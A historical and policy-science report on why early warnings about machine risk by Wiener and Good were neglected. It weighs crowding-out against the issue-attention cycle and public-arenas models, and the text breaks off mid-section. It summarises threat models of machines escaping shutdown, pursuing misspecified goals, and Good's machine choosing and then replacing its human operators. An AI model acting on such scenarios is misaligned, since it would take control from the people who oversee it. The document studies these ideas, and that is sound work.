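# Competition for public and scientific attention and the neglect of machine risk

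## Early warnings about thinking machines and the claim that they were crowded out

Machine risk is the danger that capable machines pursue ends their makers did not intend, and that nobody can stop them in time. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea to the English novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to end up ruling the world and recommended destroying them all. From about 1950, a few mathematicians involved in early computing began to treat the danger as an engineering problem. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and, at some stage, take control. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good developed the reasoning further in the 1960s, but very little work followed for more than thirty years.

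One explanation for the neglect of these early warnings is that attention is scarce, and people in those decades gave theirs first to nuclear war, then to automation and jobs, then to the environment. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly for machine risk, though it is attractive, partly because it means nobody was at fault. At least two other explanations could account for the same neglect.

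### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener rejected the common opinion that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody has put into it. He also rejected the comforting conclusion people usually draw from that opinion, that a human being can step in and change the machine's course at any time.

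Wiener had a working counterexample to that opinion in the checkers programs at IBM. The simplest game-playing programs give fixed weights to factors such as pieces won, mobility and command of the board, score each legal move, and play the one with the highest score. Opponents soon find them rigid. A learning program also stops playing from time to time, goes back over its past games, and works out which weights would have gone best with winning. It then plays on with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the list of factors, so in one sense everything had indeed been put in from outside, but he had not chosen the final weights and could not foresee the play.

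(Wiener did not oversell these programs. They were clumsy in the end game, chess programs had only reached the level of a fair amateur, and he expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time.)

The comforting conclusion fails for a different reason, which is speed. Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but they may not understand it until after it has finished the job. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall only when the car is about to hit it cannot brake in time. This part of the argument applies even to a machine no cleverer than its makers, provided that it is fast and its learning has hidden from its designer many of the steps by which it gets its results.

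Wiener's main example of a machine pursuing the wrong goal was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. If that rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared these cases to old tales in which magic grants a wish literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son.

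Wiener argued that switching off a machine takes information as well as a switch. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no information from them about where his limbs are. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He concluded that where people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. He did not think that greater intelligence would make the problem easier, because people want a slave to be both clever and obedient, and complete cleverness does not go with complete obedience.

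Wiener's 1960 paper contains little about remedies. He urged scientists to use their full powers of imagination to examine where the new techniques might lead, but he didn't propose experiments, funding or a committee, so readers he convinced had no organized effort to join.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the most famous checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in a reply in *Science* that September. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, rare malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This restates the opinion Wiener had set out to refute and does not fully answer him, because Wiener feared a machine that faithfully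 follows a badly chosen rule. Still, readers of *Science* saw a famous mathematician contradicted by the engineer who knew the program best. Samuel does not seem to have changed his mind later. Two decades on, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasted it with the one from 1960.

### Good's machine and the decades after it

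Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that people made this point "so seldom outside of science fiction" (quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*).

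Good opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His warning differed from Wiener's in that it was a proviso to this recommendation.

Unlike Wiener, Good eventually suggested that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers. He did so in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), and in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes he hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. He had also thought harder about the off switch. Wiener's concern was that the operators would not know when to use it, whereas Good described an ultraintelligent machine that recommends whom to appoint as operators, recommends paying them well, and later replaces them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians, and not rely on being able to cut the power. The article appeared in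 the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, which is some evidence against the claim that environmental problems simply took the attention machine risk needed.

Good's association had not appeared by 1980. Muehlhauser mentions a mailing list that the "extropians" (enthusiasts for radical future technologies) launched in 1991, which held hundreds of relevant discussions. The first research organisation came later. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of organised work in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and continues with the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. The Singularity Institute at first aimed to build advanced AI safely, and only later made the dangers its main focus.

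Muehlhauser's timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe gives some idea of how thin the literature was. It has nine dated entries between 1951 and 1993. Three of them belong to Good, and two start from novels. Muehlhauser called the list incomplete, and it counts original ideas rather than readers or articles. But he compiled it with research assistants while running the Singularity Institute, and it still omits Wiener's paper in *Science*.

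In an online discussion, *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, one participant guessed that the share of AI writing about risk was about the same in the early decades as at the time of the discussion, and that the whole field had simply grown about a thousandfold. The participant offered no count. If the guess is right, early researchers neglected machine risk no more than their successors did, and there were just very few of them. That would not explain why the general public also neglected the risk, or why nobody took up a proposal as modest as Good's association.

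### The claim and its counterfactual

An issue is crowded out, or displaced, when it gets less attention than it otherwise would because other issues occupy limited space. The claim that this happened to machine risk is therefore a causal one. Wiener and Good gave their warnings while nuclear war, automation and the environment filled the newspapers. Those problems crowded out machine risk if the same people, giving the same warnings about the same computers, would have received more attention had the problems been smaller. Evidence that people were busy with other issues is not enough to show this.

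A list of what people worried about in 1962 therefore doesn't prove on its own that those worries crowded out machine risk, since people are always worried about something and new issues still gain attention. The effect could also have been small. Perhaps with fewer competing issues there would have been four articles on machine risk instead of two. That would count as crowding out, but it would explain almost none of the delay until 2000. Competing issues could explain the whole delay only if their effect was very large.

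"Attention" here means the time and space that people give to an issue, such as minutes of thought, columns of newsprint or days of hearings. Worry is a feeling about how bad and how likely something is, and a person can worry about a war for a lifetime while seldom thinking of it. Resources are money, staff and posts. Wiener, for example, had an audience. Around 1950, TIME's *Come the Revolution* presented him as a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen listened, though he was warning them about automatic factories. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about him with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". This attention very possibly caused some worry, but it did not produce an institute. We therefore cannot use a poll about worry to determine what happened to newspaper space, or use either one to determine what happened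 to research money.

Competition for attention also works differently for scientists than for the general public. People can think about only so many issues each day, and the news has room for only so many. A scientist has to choose a problem and stay with it for years, and may neglect machine risk because of the ordinary work of getting a program to run, which has nothing to do with the bomb. Every institution that selects problems can handle only a limited number, a limit the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk call carrying capacity, but the limits and the competing problems differ between institutions. Other issues might have crowded machine risk out of the newspapers while computer scientists ignored it for different reasons.

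### Three explanations and what to expect from each

If competing concerns crowded out machine risk, it should get more attention when they fade and less when they surge. The dates fit this explanation but don't establish it. The Cold War ended around 1991, the extropians' list opened that same year, and Muehlhauser saw interest growing after 1993. But computers were improving throughout those years, and the internet let a few scattered enthusiasts find each other, so interest might have grown even if the competing concerns hadn't changed. Better evidence would come from a competing concern that surges or collapses suddenly for reasons unrelated to computers.

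The warning may instead have been absorbed into other issues, so that people heard it but understood it in those issues' terms. Wiener's own lead example was a nuclear war. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, his February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, the questions ran from machines getting the upper hand, to lost jobs, to whether computers could doom mankind by declaring war. If this was the usual pattern, many warnings should appear in the debates on nuclear weapons and automation. A historian who searched the archives only for a separate subject called machine risk would find little and report neglect, partly because the search was too narrow.

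The weak-claim explanation is that machine risk would have failed to win attention even with no rivals. It faced other obstacles. Samuel, an expert, denied the premise outright. Burden and colleagues describe most of the thinking before 2000 as extremely speculative, and they find it reasonable that a later sceptic, the astronomer Martin Rees, was unmoved by arguments with neither a formal framework nor observations behind them. The person who opened the online discussion about the AI pioneers proposed three reasons for their apparent calm, none of which was competition from other problems: they might have worried without later readers noticing, they might have privately known that powerful AI was far off, or the idea might have been so counter-intuitive that it took another sixty years of thinking.

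If machine risk was neglected simply because the case for it was weak, comparable hazards should have won attention in the same crowded years. A comparable hazard would be remote and technical, with no photographs or victims yet and only a few scientists warning of it at the start. If several such hazards won hearings and budgets during the Cold War, a crowded agenda cannot fully explain why machine risk did not. If they all had to wait, crowding out becomes a much more plausible explanation.

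The explanations can also be true together, which makes them harder to separate. Competition probably does the most harm to claims that are already weak, so showing that the case for machine risk was poor in 1965 would not rule out competition as a cause of its neglect. The three explanations differ most in what should have happened if fear of nuclear war had dropped while computers stayed the same. Discussion of machine risk should have increased if it had been crowded out, but hardly changed if the claim was simply weak. If the warning had been absorbed into another debate, it might finally have been considered in its own terms, or it might have faded along with that debate.

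## Downs's issue-attention cycle

The crowding-out explanation needs an account of how public problems gain attention and lose it to one another. The American economist Anthony Downs offered one in *Up and Down with Ecology*, published in *The Public Interest* in 1972 and reprinted in Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). He wanted to explain why Americans had suddenly become so interested in the environment, which had changed much more slowly than their attitudes.

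Public concern about pollution rose sharply between 1965 and 1970. *Environment an enduring concern*, an article from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reports that in 1965 Gallup showed people a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to most. Only 17 percent picked air and water pollution, which came ninth, just behind highway safety. In late April 1970, just after Earth Day, 53 percent picked pollution, and only crime ranked higher.

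Downs thought that public interest in most domestic "crises" follows a cycle of excitement and boredom more closely than it follows real conditions.

### The five stages

In the pre-problem stage, something bad is going on and a few experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public isn't. Downs believed that conditions are usually far worse at this point than when the public takes notice. He gave racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples.

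He called the next stage "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm." A dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, makes people aware of the problem, and they quickly become confident that society can solve it. Politicians feel pressure to agree. Downs traced the public's confidence to an American habit of treating every obstacle as external to society, so that enough effort will remove it without any change to society itself.

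Then people realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem. Cars cause traffic jams and much of the smog, but millions of Americans like having cars and keep buying more. Sometimes a technical fix removes the harm and requires only money. The public at first assumes that nearly every problem has such a fix. Downs thought there usually isn't one, because somebody benefits from the arrangement that does the damage.

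Interest now declines gradually. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering the stage of alarmed discovery, and because it is newer, it has a stronger claim on public attention.

In the post-problem stage, the issue receives less attention, with occasional revivals of interest. Parts of it may become attached to whatever problem dominates next. This resembles what this report calls absorption, except that Downs was describing problems that had already been prominent in their own right. The agencies and programmes that people set up during the excitement usually survive. For this reason, Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention, on average, than one the public had never discovered.

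Downs expected the environment's cycle to last longer than most, according to the opinion blog Power Line. Polls from the 1970s partly support him. When the Harris poll asked people to name the two or three biggest problems in their own words, mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970. But when Harris asked directly about air pollution, the share calling it "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in 1976, so concern grew even though pollution came to mind less often.

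These polls also help separate two causes that Downs combined in the stage of decline. People may lose interest in a problem because they have seen what it would cost to solve, or because another problem has replaced it. Only the second is crowding out. In another pollster's surveys, the share of Americans who said they would rather pay higher prices and taxes than have more pollution rose from 60 percent in 1975 to 68 percent in 1977, so the cost does not seem to have put them off. Meanwhile, the country faced an energy crisis, inflation and unemployment, and Resources for the Future attributed the drop in mentions mainly to the rise of other issues and to what was dominating the news. I would not rely on this evidence too heavily, since it is easy to tell a pollster that you would pay, and support for more environmental spending had recently weakened a little. Still, in Downs's own example,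 people seem to have lost interest more because other problems replaced it than because of the cost.

### The three conditions, and machine risk in 1960

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these generally share three features to some degree. First, a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Downs gave the example of the riots, which held public attention while television showed them every night and lost it when the coverage stopped. He argued that a problem must be dramatic to keep the public's interest because much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment" (quoted in Simonpoli, 2023).

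Machine risk in 1960 fits these conditions poorly. Nobody had yet been harmed, so there was no suffering minority, and Wiener's examples of the war machine and the bottle factory were both imaginary.

The condition about benefits is only partly met. Manufacturers, computer companies and the armed forces all stood to gain from faster and more capable machines, and would have had reasons to resist limits on them. But Downs meant arrangements that were already hurting somebody, and these arrangements weren't doing so, at least not in the way Wiener feared.

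Machine risk comes closest to meeting the condition about excitement. A machine that turns on its makers is a good story, and novelists had been telling it for decades. But it was dull as news, because television crews had nothing to film when a program adjusted the weights in a scoring formula.

Downs meant his conditions to identify problems that the public discovers and then drops. A problem that fails them might hold attention for decades or never get any, so failing them does not explain why machine risk stayed obscure. Downs, who was writing about harms that already existed, also remarked that a problem is usually worst before the public notices it. That was not true of the harm Wiener forecast, because the danger from machines was tiny in 1960 and grew as computers improved.

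### A test on federal agencies

Downs based the cycle on his impressions rather than on measurements. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) looked for it in the structure of the US federal government. They used the official government manual to record each time the government started, abolished or replaced an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. They sorted the resulting 2,071 events by policy area and decade.

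They preferred organisations to budgets as a measure of attention because a budget can grow without anyone paying attention, for instance when more people qualify for a benefit, whereas creating an agency usually requires a law. The drawback is that an agency can change what it does without changing its structure. The Army Corps of Engineers became much more concerned with the environment in this period, but that change hardly shows up in the count.

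Almost every policy area had a clear peak, and the peaks came at different times. Public works, agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, under the New Deal. Defence, international affairs and housing peaked in the 1940s, welfare and transportation in the 1960s, and health, energy and justice in the 1970s. The environment had no events before the 1960s, then 11 in that decade and 22 in the 1970s.

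Peters and Hogwood also found that activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim that problems keep some of the attention they gain. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only five policy areas and one of them, education, peaked in the 1970s by the paper's own counts and so has no later decade to compare. The average also leaves out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and showed no lasting rise. The paper's "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, and once you allow for the extra years, transportation had fewer changes after its peak than before. The increases in defence, international affairs and welfare hold up.

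To check whether the peaks in organisational activity were related to public opinion, they compared them with 79 Gallup polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and organisational activity peaked in the same decade. In four more, organisational activity peaked a decade later. Welfare was the only area where it peaked first. Decades are a coarse unit, but agencies seem to roughly follow public concern.

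### The quiet 1950s

No policy area peaked in the 1950s. The decade had 293 events, the fewest of the five, even though the data for the 1930s cover less than seven years. Wiener gave his lecture in December 1959, so he was apparently warning a government that had not been taking on much. This seems to count against the crowding-out explanation.

The count cannot show that, though, because it records changes rather than workload. An agency that works at full capacity for ten years without a reorganisation adds nothing to it. Washington had built up its defence organisations in the 1940s, and officials still had to run them in the 1950s, when defence accounted for 28 percent of all events. The decade may also have been quiet because the Eisenhower administration disliked starting agencies, whatever the public was thinking about. The count also covers only federal agencies, so it does not measure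 how much room there was for machine risk in newspapers or computer laboratories.

The figures for the following decade are suggestive but no more conclusive. Defence events fell from 81 in the 1950s to 29 in the 1960s, while events in all other areas together rose from 212 to 315. This could be because defence had been holding other matters back, or because the government had become more ambitious, as it did with the War on Poverty.

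Some evidence suggests that a new problem could get onto the agenda in the 1950s. *Pollution, Political Agendas, and Policy Windows* (1996) dates the rise of pollution as a national issue in the United States to the late 1950s, years before the jump in Gallup's figures.

### Criticisms of the cycle

The most common criticism is that Downs neglected the lasting effects of public attention. A burst of interest can produce an agency with a budget, a professional staff and a group of people who depend on it, all of whom have reasons to keep the issue alive. In the next debate, nobody has to argue that the problem is the government's business. Defenders can reply that Downs said much of this himself. He pointed out that the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the War on Poverty, still existed after poverty faded as an issue and had had real successes.

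That reply is fair, but it does not answer a more specific complaint from Peters and Hogwood. Downs never made clear whether people realise the cost of solving a problem before or after the government acts. If they realise it before, the issue may fade and leave nothing. If they realise it afterwards, the new agencies already exist and will not disappear when the public loses interest. The order matters for machine risk because even a short burst of public alarm in the 1960s might have left behind something like the association Good asked for.

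Some issues also fail to fade. Gun control in the United States used to follow the cycle closely, with a shocking crime leading to demands for new laws and then silence. In *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around*, Goss and Lacombe collected about 4,500 letters to the editors of four newspapers from 1980 to 2019. They found that supporters of gun regulation, who had earlier written mainly after particular events, had become steadily engaged. They attribute the change to repeated threats, from mass shootings and from efforts to loosen gun laws, combined with growing hostility between the parties.

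Downs's conditions are useful only if we apply them before we know the outcome. A defender of Downs could say that gun control no longer meets them, because regular mass shootings keep it dramatic. But if we decide whether a problem is exciting by checking whether people still pay attention to it, no issue could ever count against the cycle.

Others doubt the pattern itself. Hilgartner and Bosk objected to the fixed order of stages because a problem can be in several at once. In Canada, the political scientist Michael Howlett compared the cycle with records of attention to nuclear energy and acid rain from 1977 to 1992, and found little support for it. Stuart Soroka criticised his data, his statistics and his reading of the theory, and Howlett (1999) replied in the same issue of the *Canadian Journal of Political Science*. Downs had allowed for some variation by letting the stages differ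 in length and claiming only that they almost always come in this order.

### Why a problem stays in the first stage

In the decades after 1960, machine risk was in what Downs would have called the pre-problem stage, when a few experts were alarmed but the public was not. His theory explains little about why a problem stays at that stage. He wrote that the public discovers a problem because of dramatic events "or for other reasons", which he did not list.

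In Downs's account, competition matters mainly at the stage of decline, when an old issue loses its audience to a new and more interesting one. The crowding-out explanation requires the opposite, that nuclear war and automation, both already familiar, kept out a new and rather startling idea. To explain the neglect of machine risk, Downs's account therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps that machine risk kept losing to other new issues, such as the riots and then pollution. Events drew attention to those issues, while machine risk had no such events. That is possible, but the lack of events would then explain the neglect at least as much as competition does.

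Nuclear war fits the theory poorly. Downs limited his claims to domestic problems, and Peters and Hogwood remarked that nobody could have expected the Second World War to fade from attention because the public got bored with it. A continuing threat of nuclear war might likewise have held attention for decades, without the decline that allows other issues to gain attention.

Later research on public policy has examined why some known problems never become active political issues. *The Politics of Problem Solving* (Anzia 2025) compares two American problems, unaffordable housing, which politicians are now trying to solve, and underfunded public pensions, which they mostly are not. Anzia attributes the difference to the features of the policies, which interests are organised, and the politics that created each problem. Organised interests were less favourable to action on machine risk in 1960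 than they are to action on pensions now. Companies and armed forces wanted better computers, and no group existed whose members would lose money or work if Wiener was right and was ignored.

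## Hilgartner and Bosk's public arenas model

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) thought it was a serious weakness that Downs described the career of one problem at a time, because what happens to a problem depends heavily on the other problems around it. They treated public attention as a scarce resource and asked why some conditions receive it while others that are just as harmful are ignored. For instance, they asked why laboratory animals got more attention than the native peoples of Latin America, some of whom faced extermination.

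Hilgartner and Bosk defined a social problem as a condition, real or supposed, that people label as a problem in public. By this definition, a danger can exist for decades without being a social problem, and a problem can drop out of public discussion even though the condition hasn't improved. People could label an enormous number of conditions this way, but very few dominate public discussion. Some others get a little attention because small groups of professionals and activists keep raising them, and the great majority get almost none. Problems also move between these levels. The energy crisis of the mid-1970s stayed near the top for several years before it faded, while poverty and the threat of nuclear war have faded and come back.

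### Arenas and what they have room for

Hilgartner and Bosk argued that people in particular institutions, rather than "society" or "public opinion", choose among social problems. They called these institutions public arenas, which include legislatures, courts, newspapers, television, films, books, foundations, churches, professional societies and research communities. They called the people who promote, manage or report on problems in these arenas operatives. Operatives include campaigners, but also television producers, lawyers and public relations staff, for whom a social problem may be routine work.

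Every arena has a carrying capacity, and so does every person working in it. Hilgartner and Bosk gave examples of what runs out:

| Who is choosing | What runs out |
|---|---|
| Newspaper | Column space, reporters and editors, time to prepare a story, travel money |
| Television news | Minutes of airtime |
| Foundation | Total budget, money already committed to existing programmes, staff time |
| Congressional committee | Hearing schedule, number of members, budget, political cost of acting |
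| Politician | Own time, staff time, budget, access to free publicity |
| Member of the public | Time, money for causes, "surplus compassion", social cost of joining in |

These limits can be tight. In 1960 the evening news on American network television lasted 15 minutes, enough for about seven two-minute stories. A hypothetical committee that sits for 40 days a year and gives each subject two days can hear only 20 subjects a year, however many deserve a hearing. A hypothetical foundation that spends $5 million a year and has promised $4 million to existing programmes has $1 million for everything new.

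Surplus compassion is the concern people have left for matters outside their own immediate lives. Hilgartner and Bosk thought that a person's main role in life, such as being a businessman or the mother of small children, largely determines what they worry about first, and that they may have little concern left for anything else. But the amount of surplus compassion may not be fixed. Meirick and Edy (2019) argued in *Consensus without focus* that news coverage can widen the range of problems the public cares about by creating shared concern about things beyond personal experience.

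Hilgartner and Bosk concluded that the number of social problems depends on the arenas' carrying capacity, not on how many harmful conditions exist. They also concluded that unless the arenas grow, when one problem rises, one or more others tend to decline.

Hilgartner and Bosk qualified the second conclusion in a way that weakens the crowding-out explanation, which it resembles. Competition among all problems can be intense while competition between any two is slight, because each takes up only a small part of the total. A single rival has to be very large to matter much, though nuclear war might be large enough.

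Even a subject that takes up a large share of attention crowds out only some of the others. Suppose a committee has 200 possible subjects and room for 20, and nuclear weapons take up 10 of the places. If the weapons disappeared, the next 10 subjects would get in, but a subject ranked 130 places further down would still get nothing. Capacity determines how many subjects get in, while the committee's reasons for preferring one subject to another determine how they are ranked. Crowding out by nuclear weapons can therefore explain the neglect of machine risk only if machine risk was already ranked high enough to be among the next to get in.

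### How people in the arenas choose

Drama helps a problem win attention in every arena. Editors, donors and officials hear far more appeals than they can answer, so operatives present problems briefly and vividly, usually combining authoritative-looking facts with emotional language. An executive producer of NBC's evening news told his staff that each story should have the attributes of fiction, including a conflict and a beginning, middle and end. Hilgartner and Bosk expected simple explanations built on familiar political myths to beat subtle analysis under these conditions.

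In Hilgartner and Bosk's account, a complete claim also identifies who or what is responsible and offers a remedy. People who want to stop a problem from growing try to make it seem less dramatic. They may deny that the condition exists, call other matters more urgent, portray the people raising the alarm as ignorant, or argue that no solution is possible.

Problems lose their drama with repetition. Once audiences have seen the same images many times, editors look for another subject, and researchers and foundations may do the same. Repetition can also make a whole class of problems less dramatic. After repeated warnings about carcinogens, part of the American public seemed to conclude that everything causes cancer. Operatives therefore keep looking for new symbols and events to attach to an old problem.

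Some problems also suit the interests of powerful people or the wider culture better than others. Americans in the 1980s were preoccupied with health, so problems that operatives could describe in medical terms had an advantage. Political and economic elites can sponsor a problem or help keep it out of discussion.

Each arena also has its own routines. Legislatures work in sessions, and grant-giving bodies set priorities by the financial year, so a problem that is growing when they make those decisions does better than one that peaks a few months later. Newspapers sort events into established categories. Hilgartner and Bosk cited Schoenfeld, Meier and Griffin, who found that early environmental stories did not fit these categories and often had no natural place in the paper and no suitable reporter.

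Because the rules differ, a problem can survive in one arena while failing in the others. The activist Jeremy Rifkin opposed the release of genetically engineered microbes when the federal government, large companies and most scientists regarded genetic engineering as beneficial. Federal environmental laws gave him grounds to sue, and the lawsuits and the press coverage they attracted kept the issue alive.

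More often, success in one arena spreads to others. Journalists read one another's work, legislators' aides watch the news, and foundations invite research proposals on subjects the public has begun to worry about. These links can make attention to a problem grow quickly in many places at once, until limited space and boredom slow it. They work partly because operatives who deal with the same problem know each other across institutions. Environmental campaigners, industry lobbyists, specialised lawyers, regulators and trade editors spend much of their time opposing one another, but they also create work for one another and together keep the environment on the agenda.

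Hilgartner and Bosk also listed the research community among the arenas. They cited Naomi Aronson's work on nutrition, which described natural scientists promoting a social problem partly to win political and financial support for their research. A research community can neglect a problem for the same kinds of reasons as a newspaper, because it has a limited number of grants, posts and working years, and its members switch topics when a subject loses its novelty or funding shifts elsewhere.

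### Competition over what the problem is

Besides problems competing for space, rival definitions of the same situation compete for acceptance. Hilgartner and Bosk took an example from the sociologist Joseph Gusfield. Deaths in car crashes after drinking could be defined as a problem of irresponsible drivers, cars that protect their occupants badly, poorly designed roads, a transport system that depends too much on cars, or the place of alcohol in adult social life. Each definition leads to a different policy. Newspapers might cover the deaths extensively for years but discuss only the drivers.

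Absorption, in which people hear a warning as part of another issue, is a defeat in this second competition. It can happen even in an arena with plenty of room. Suppose a magazine gives ten pages to the dangers of thinking machines, and all ten are about unemployment. The magazine would leave out Wiener's fear that a machine might faithfully pursue a badly chosen goal because the editor had a different idea of the danger, not because it lacked space.

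The two competitions affect each other. A definition that links a new danger to a problem already on the agenda can get the danger into print sooner. Wiener may have gained readers by using nuclear war as his main example, but those readers could easily have concluded that nuclear weapons were the problem and that machines needed no separate attention.

### Machine risk around 1960

Few documents record why editors, officials and funders passed over machine risk, so the reasoning has to rest largely on the model. The problem clearly had almost no operatives. Wiener was the most prominent, and he had other work. Good did not publish his paper on ultraintelligent machines until 1965, the year after Wiener died. There seems to have been no lobbyist, official or reporter who specialised in the danger and could have carried it from one arena to another.

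The claim was also incomplete, since Wiener identified no culprit and offered little remedy. His story had drama, and the learning checkers program gave him something new to report, but by then he had been warning about machines for about ten years. Without an accident or some other event, he could not easily make the subject seem new again.

Newspapers and magazines nevertheless gave him coverage, as the pieces in TIME and U.S. News & World Report show. An editor who ran one such piece might have run several if there had been less other news, so crowding out is more plausible here than in most arenas. The categories of news were probably also a problem, and more space would not have fixed it. A newspaper could send a labour reporter to write about automation and a defence reporter to write about missiles, but a machine with the wrong goal was neither reporter's subject unless it put people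 out of work or started a war.

Television had less room than print and needed pictures. A slow news day might have freed two minutes for Wiener, but a producer would still have had to find something to film.

Congress had few hearing days, and a member who wanted to use one for machine risk would have had to explain what law might result. Members whose constituents were worried about their jobs had an obvious reason to ask about automation, but machine risk had no comparable constituency. If Congress had been less busy, a committee might have invited Wiener to speak, though more likely about employment or defence than about machine risk.

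The courts would have rejected the claim even if they had the capacity to hear it. Nobody had suffered an injury of the kind Wiener described, and no statute gave campaigners the opening that environmental law later gave Rifkin.

Foundations could have paid for a study or a conference before anyone was harmed. But they normally need an applicant, and Wiener did not ask for money in his 1960 paper. Good did not propose an association until 1970. Perhaps people with similar worries thought applying was hopeless because funders were interested in other things. This kind of crowding out would leave no rejected proposals, so it would be hard to distinguish from a simple lack of applicants.

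Novels and films had room for dangerous machines and had long featured them. Good complained that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. This looks like what Hilgartner and Bosk called a niche, where a problem persists in one arena without spreading to others. Fiction may even have hurt the claim in other arenas, because a machine with a will of its own suits a story better than one that maximises the output of bottles. When Samuel denied that machines have a will, he was attacking the version of the claim that readers knew from fiction.

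Samuel's reply is also a good example of taking the drama out of a problem by denying that the condition exists. It probably did the most damage among researchers, who had reason to trust the engineer who wrote the program.

The research community heard the claim, first at Wiener's Chicago lecture and then in *Science*. To take it further, someone would have had to choose to work on machine risk for years. Machine risk competed mostly with other problems in computing, where a researcher could build something and see whether it worked. It was much harder to see how to test a method for controlling machines that did not yet exist. The armed forces, which funded a large part of American computer research, wanted machines that did more. Fear of nuclear war, the supposed rival, very likely increased the money and posts available in computing, so it may have enlarged this arena's capacity while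 influencing what people used it for.

On this reading, a shortage of space could have mattered a good deal in the press and somewhat in Congress. Elsewhere, the claim seems to have failed before space became a constraint, because the courts had no case, the foundations had no applicant and the laboratories had no method. The two explanations overlap somewhat, since selection is strict because space is scarce. An editor with unlimited pages would not need to care whether a story was dramatic. Still, the model gives only modest support to the idea that machine risk would have received attention next if nuclear war had not taken its place.

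### Global warming and the summer of 1988

Global warming, too, was once a danger that few people could see, forecast by a small number of scientists. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, used the case to extend Hilgartner and Bosk's model. Scientists' claims about warming attracted little public attention until the summer of 1988, when extraordinary heat and drought in the United States created what he called a social scare. He concluded that the public is most likely to accept environmental claims, and to press politicians about them, when the claims "piggyback on dramatic real-world events". He thought the same was true of the nuclear threat.

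Ungar's main addition to the model was that audiences become more or less receptive over time. A scientist can make the same claim to the same newspaper and get a different response because of the weather. As concern about the heat faded, people became less receptive, and by 1992 global warming had lost some of its standing as a "celebrity" problem.

The summer heat of 1988 drew attention to global warming partly because there were people ready to explain it, as almost nobody would have been in 1960. According to an essay in *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history on the website of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), scientific opinion had settled on warming as the most likely prospect by the end of the 1970s. Some scientists had already gone directly to the public, and a few politicians had taken up the issue. The scientists who spoke out in 1988 also had new evidence that rapid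 change might be imminent.

For this reason, the case fits the crowding-out explanation only loosely. Global warming gained public attention because an event made it vivid and operatives were ready to use that event. The Cold War was also easing in 1988, which might have left more room for other worries, but Ungar's explanation does not depend on that.

He suggested that social scares could be important for future problems involving new technologies. Machine risk had no such scare in 1960, and it is hard to say what event could have served as one. If a factory machine had killed a worker, people would probably have called it a problem of industrial safety. An event supports a particular definition of a problem only if it appears to illustrate it, and people have difficulty recognising from outside that a machine is pursuing the wrong goal unless they have already been taught to look for this.

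### Whether the internet adds capacity

Hilgartner and Bosk wrote when printing and broadcasting were expensive. Anyone can now start a website, and a website has no fixed number of columns, so the internet might seem to have removed the limit the model depends on.

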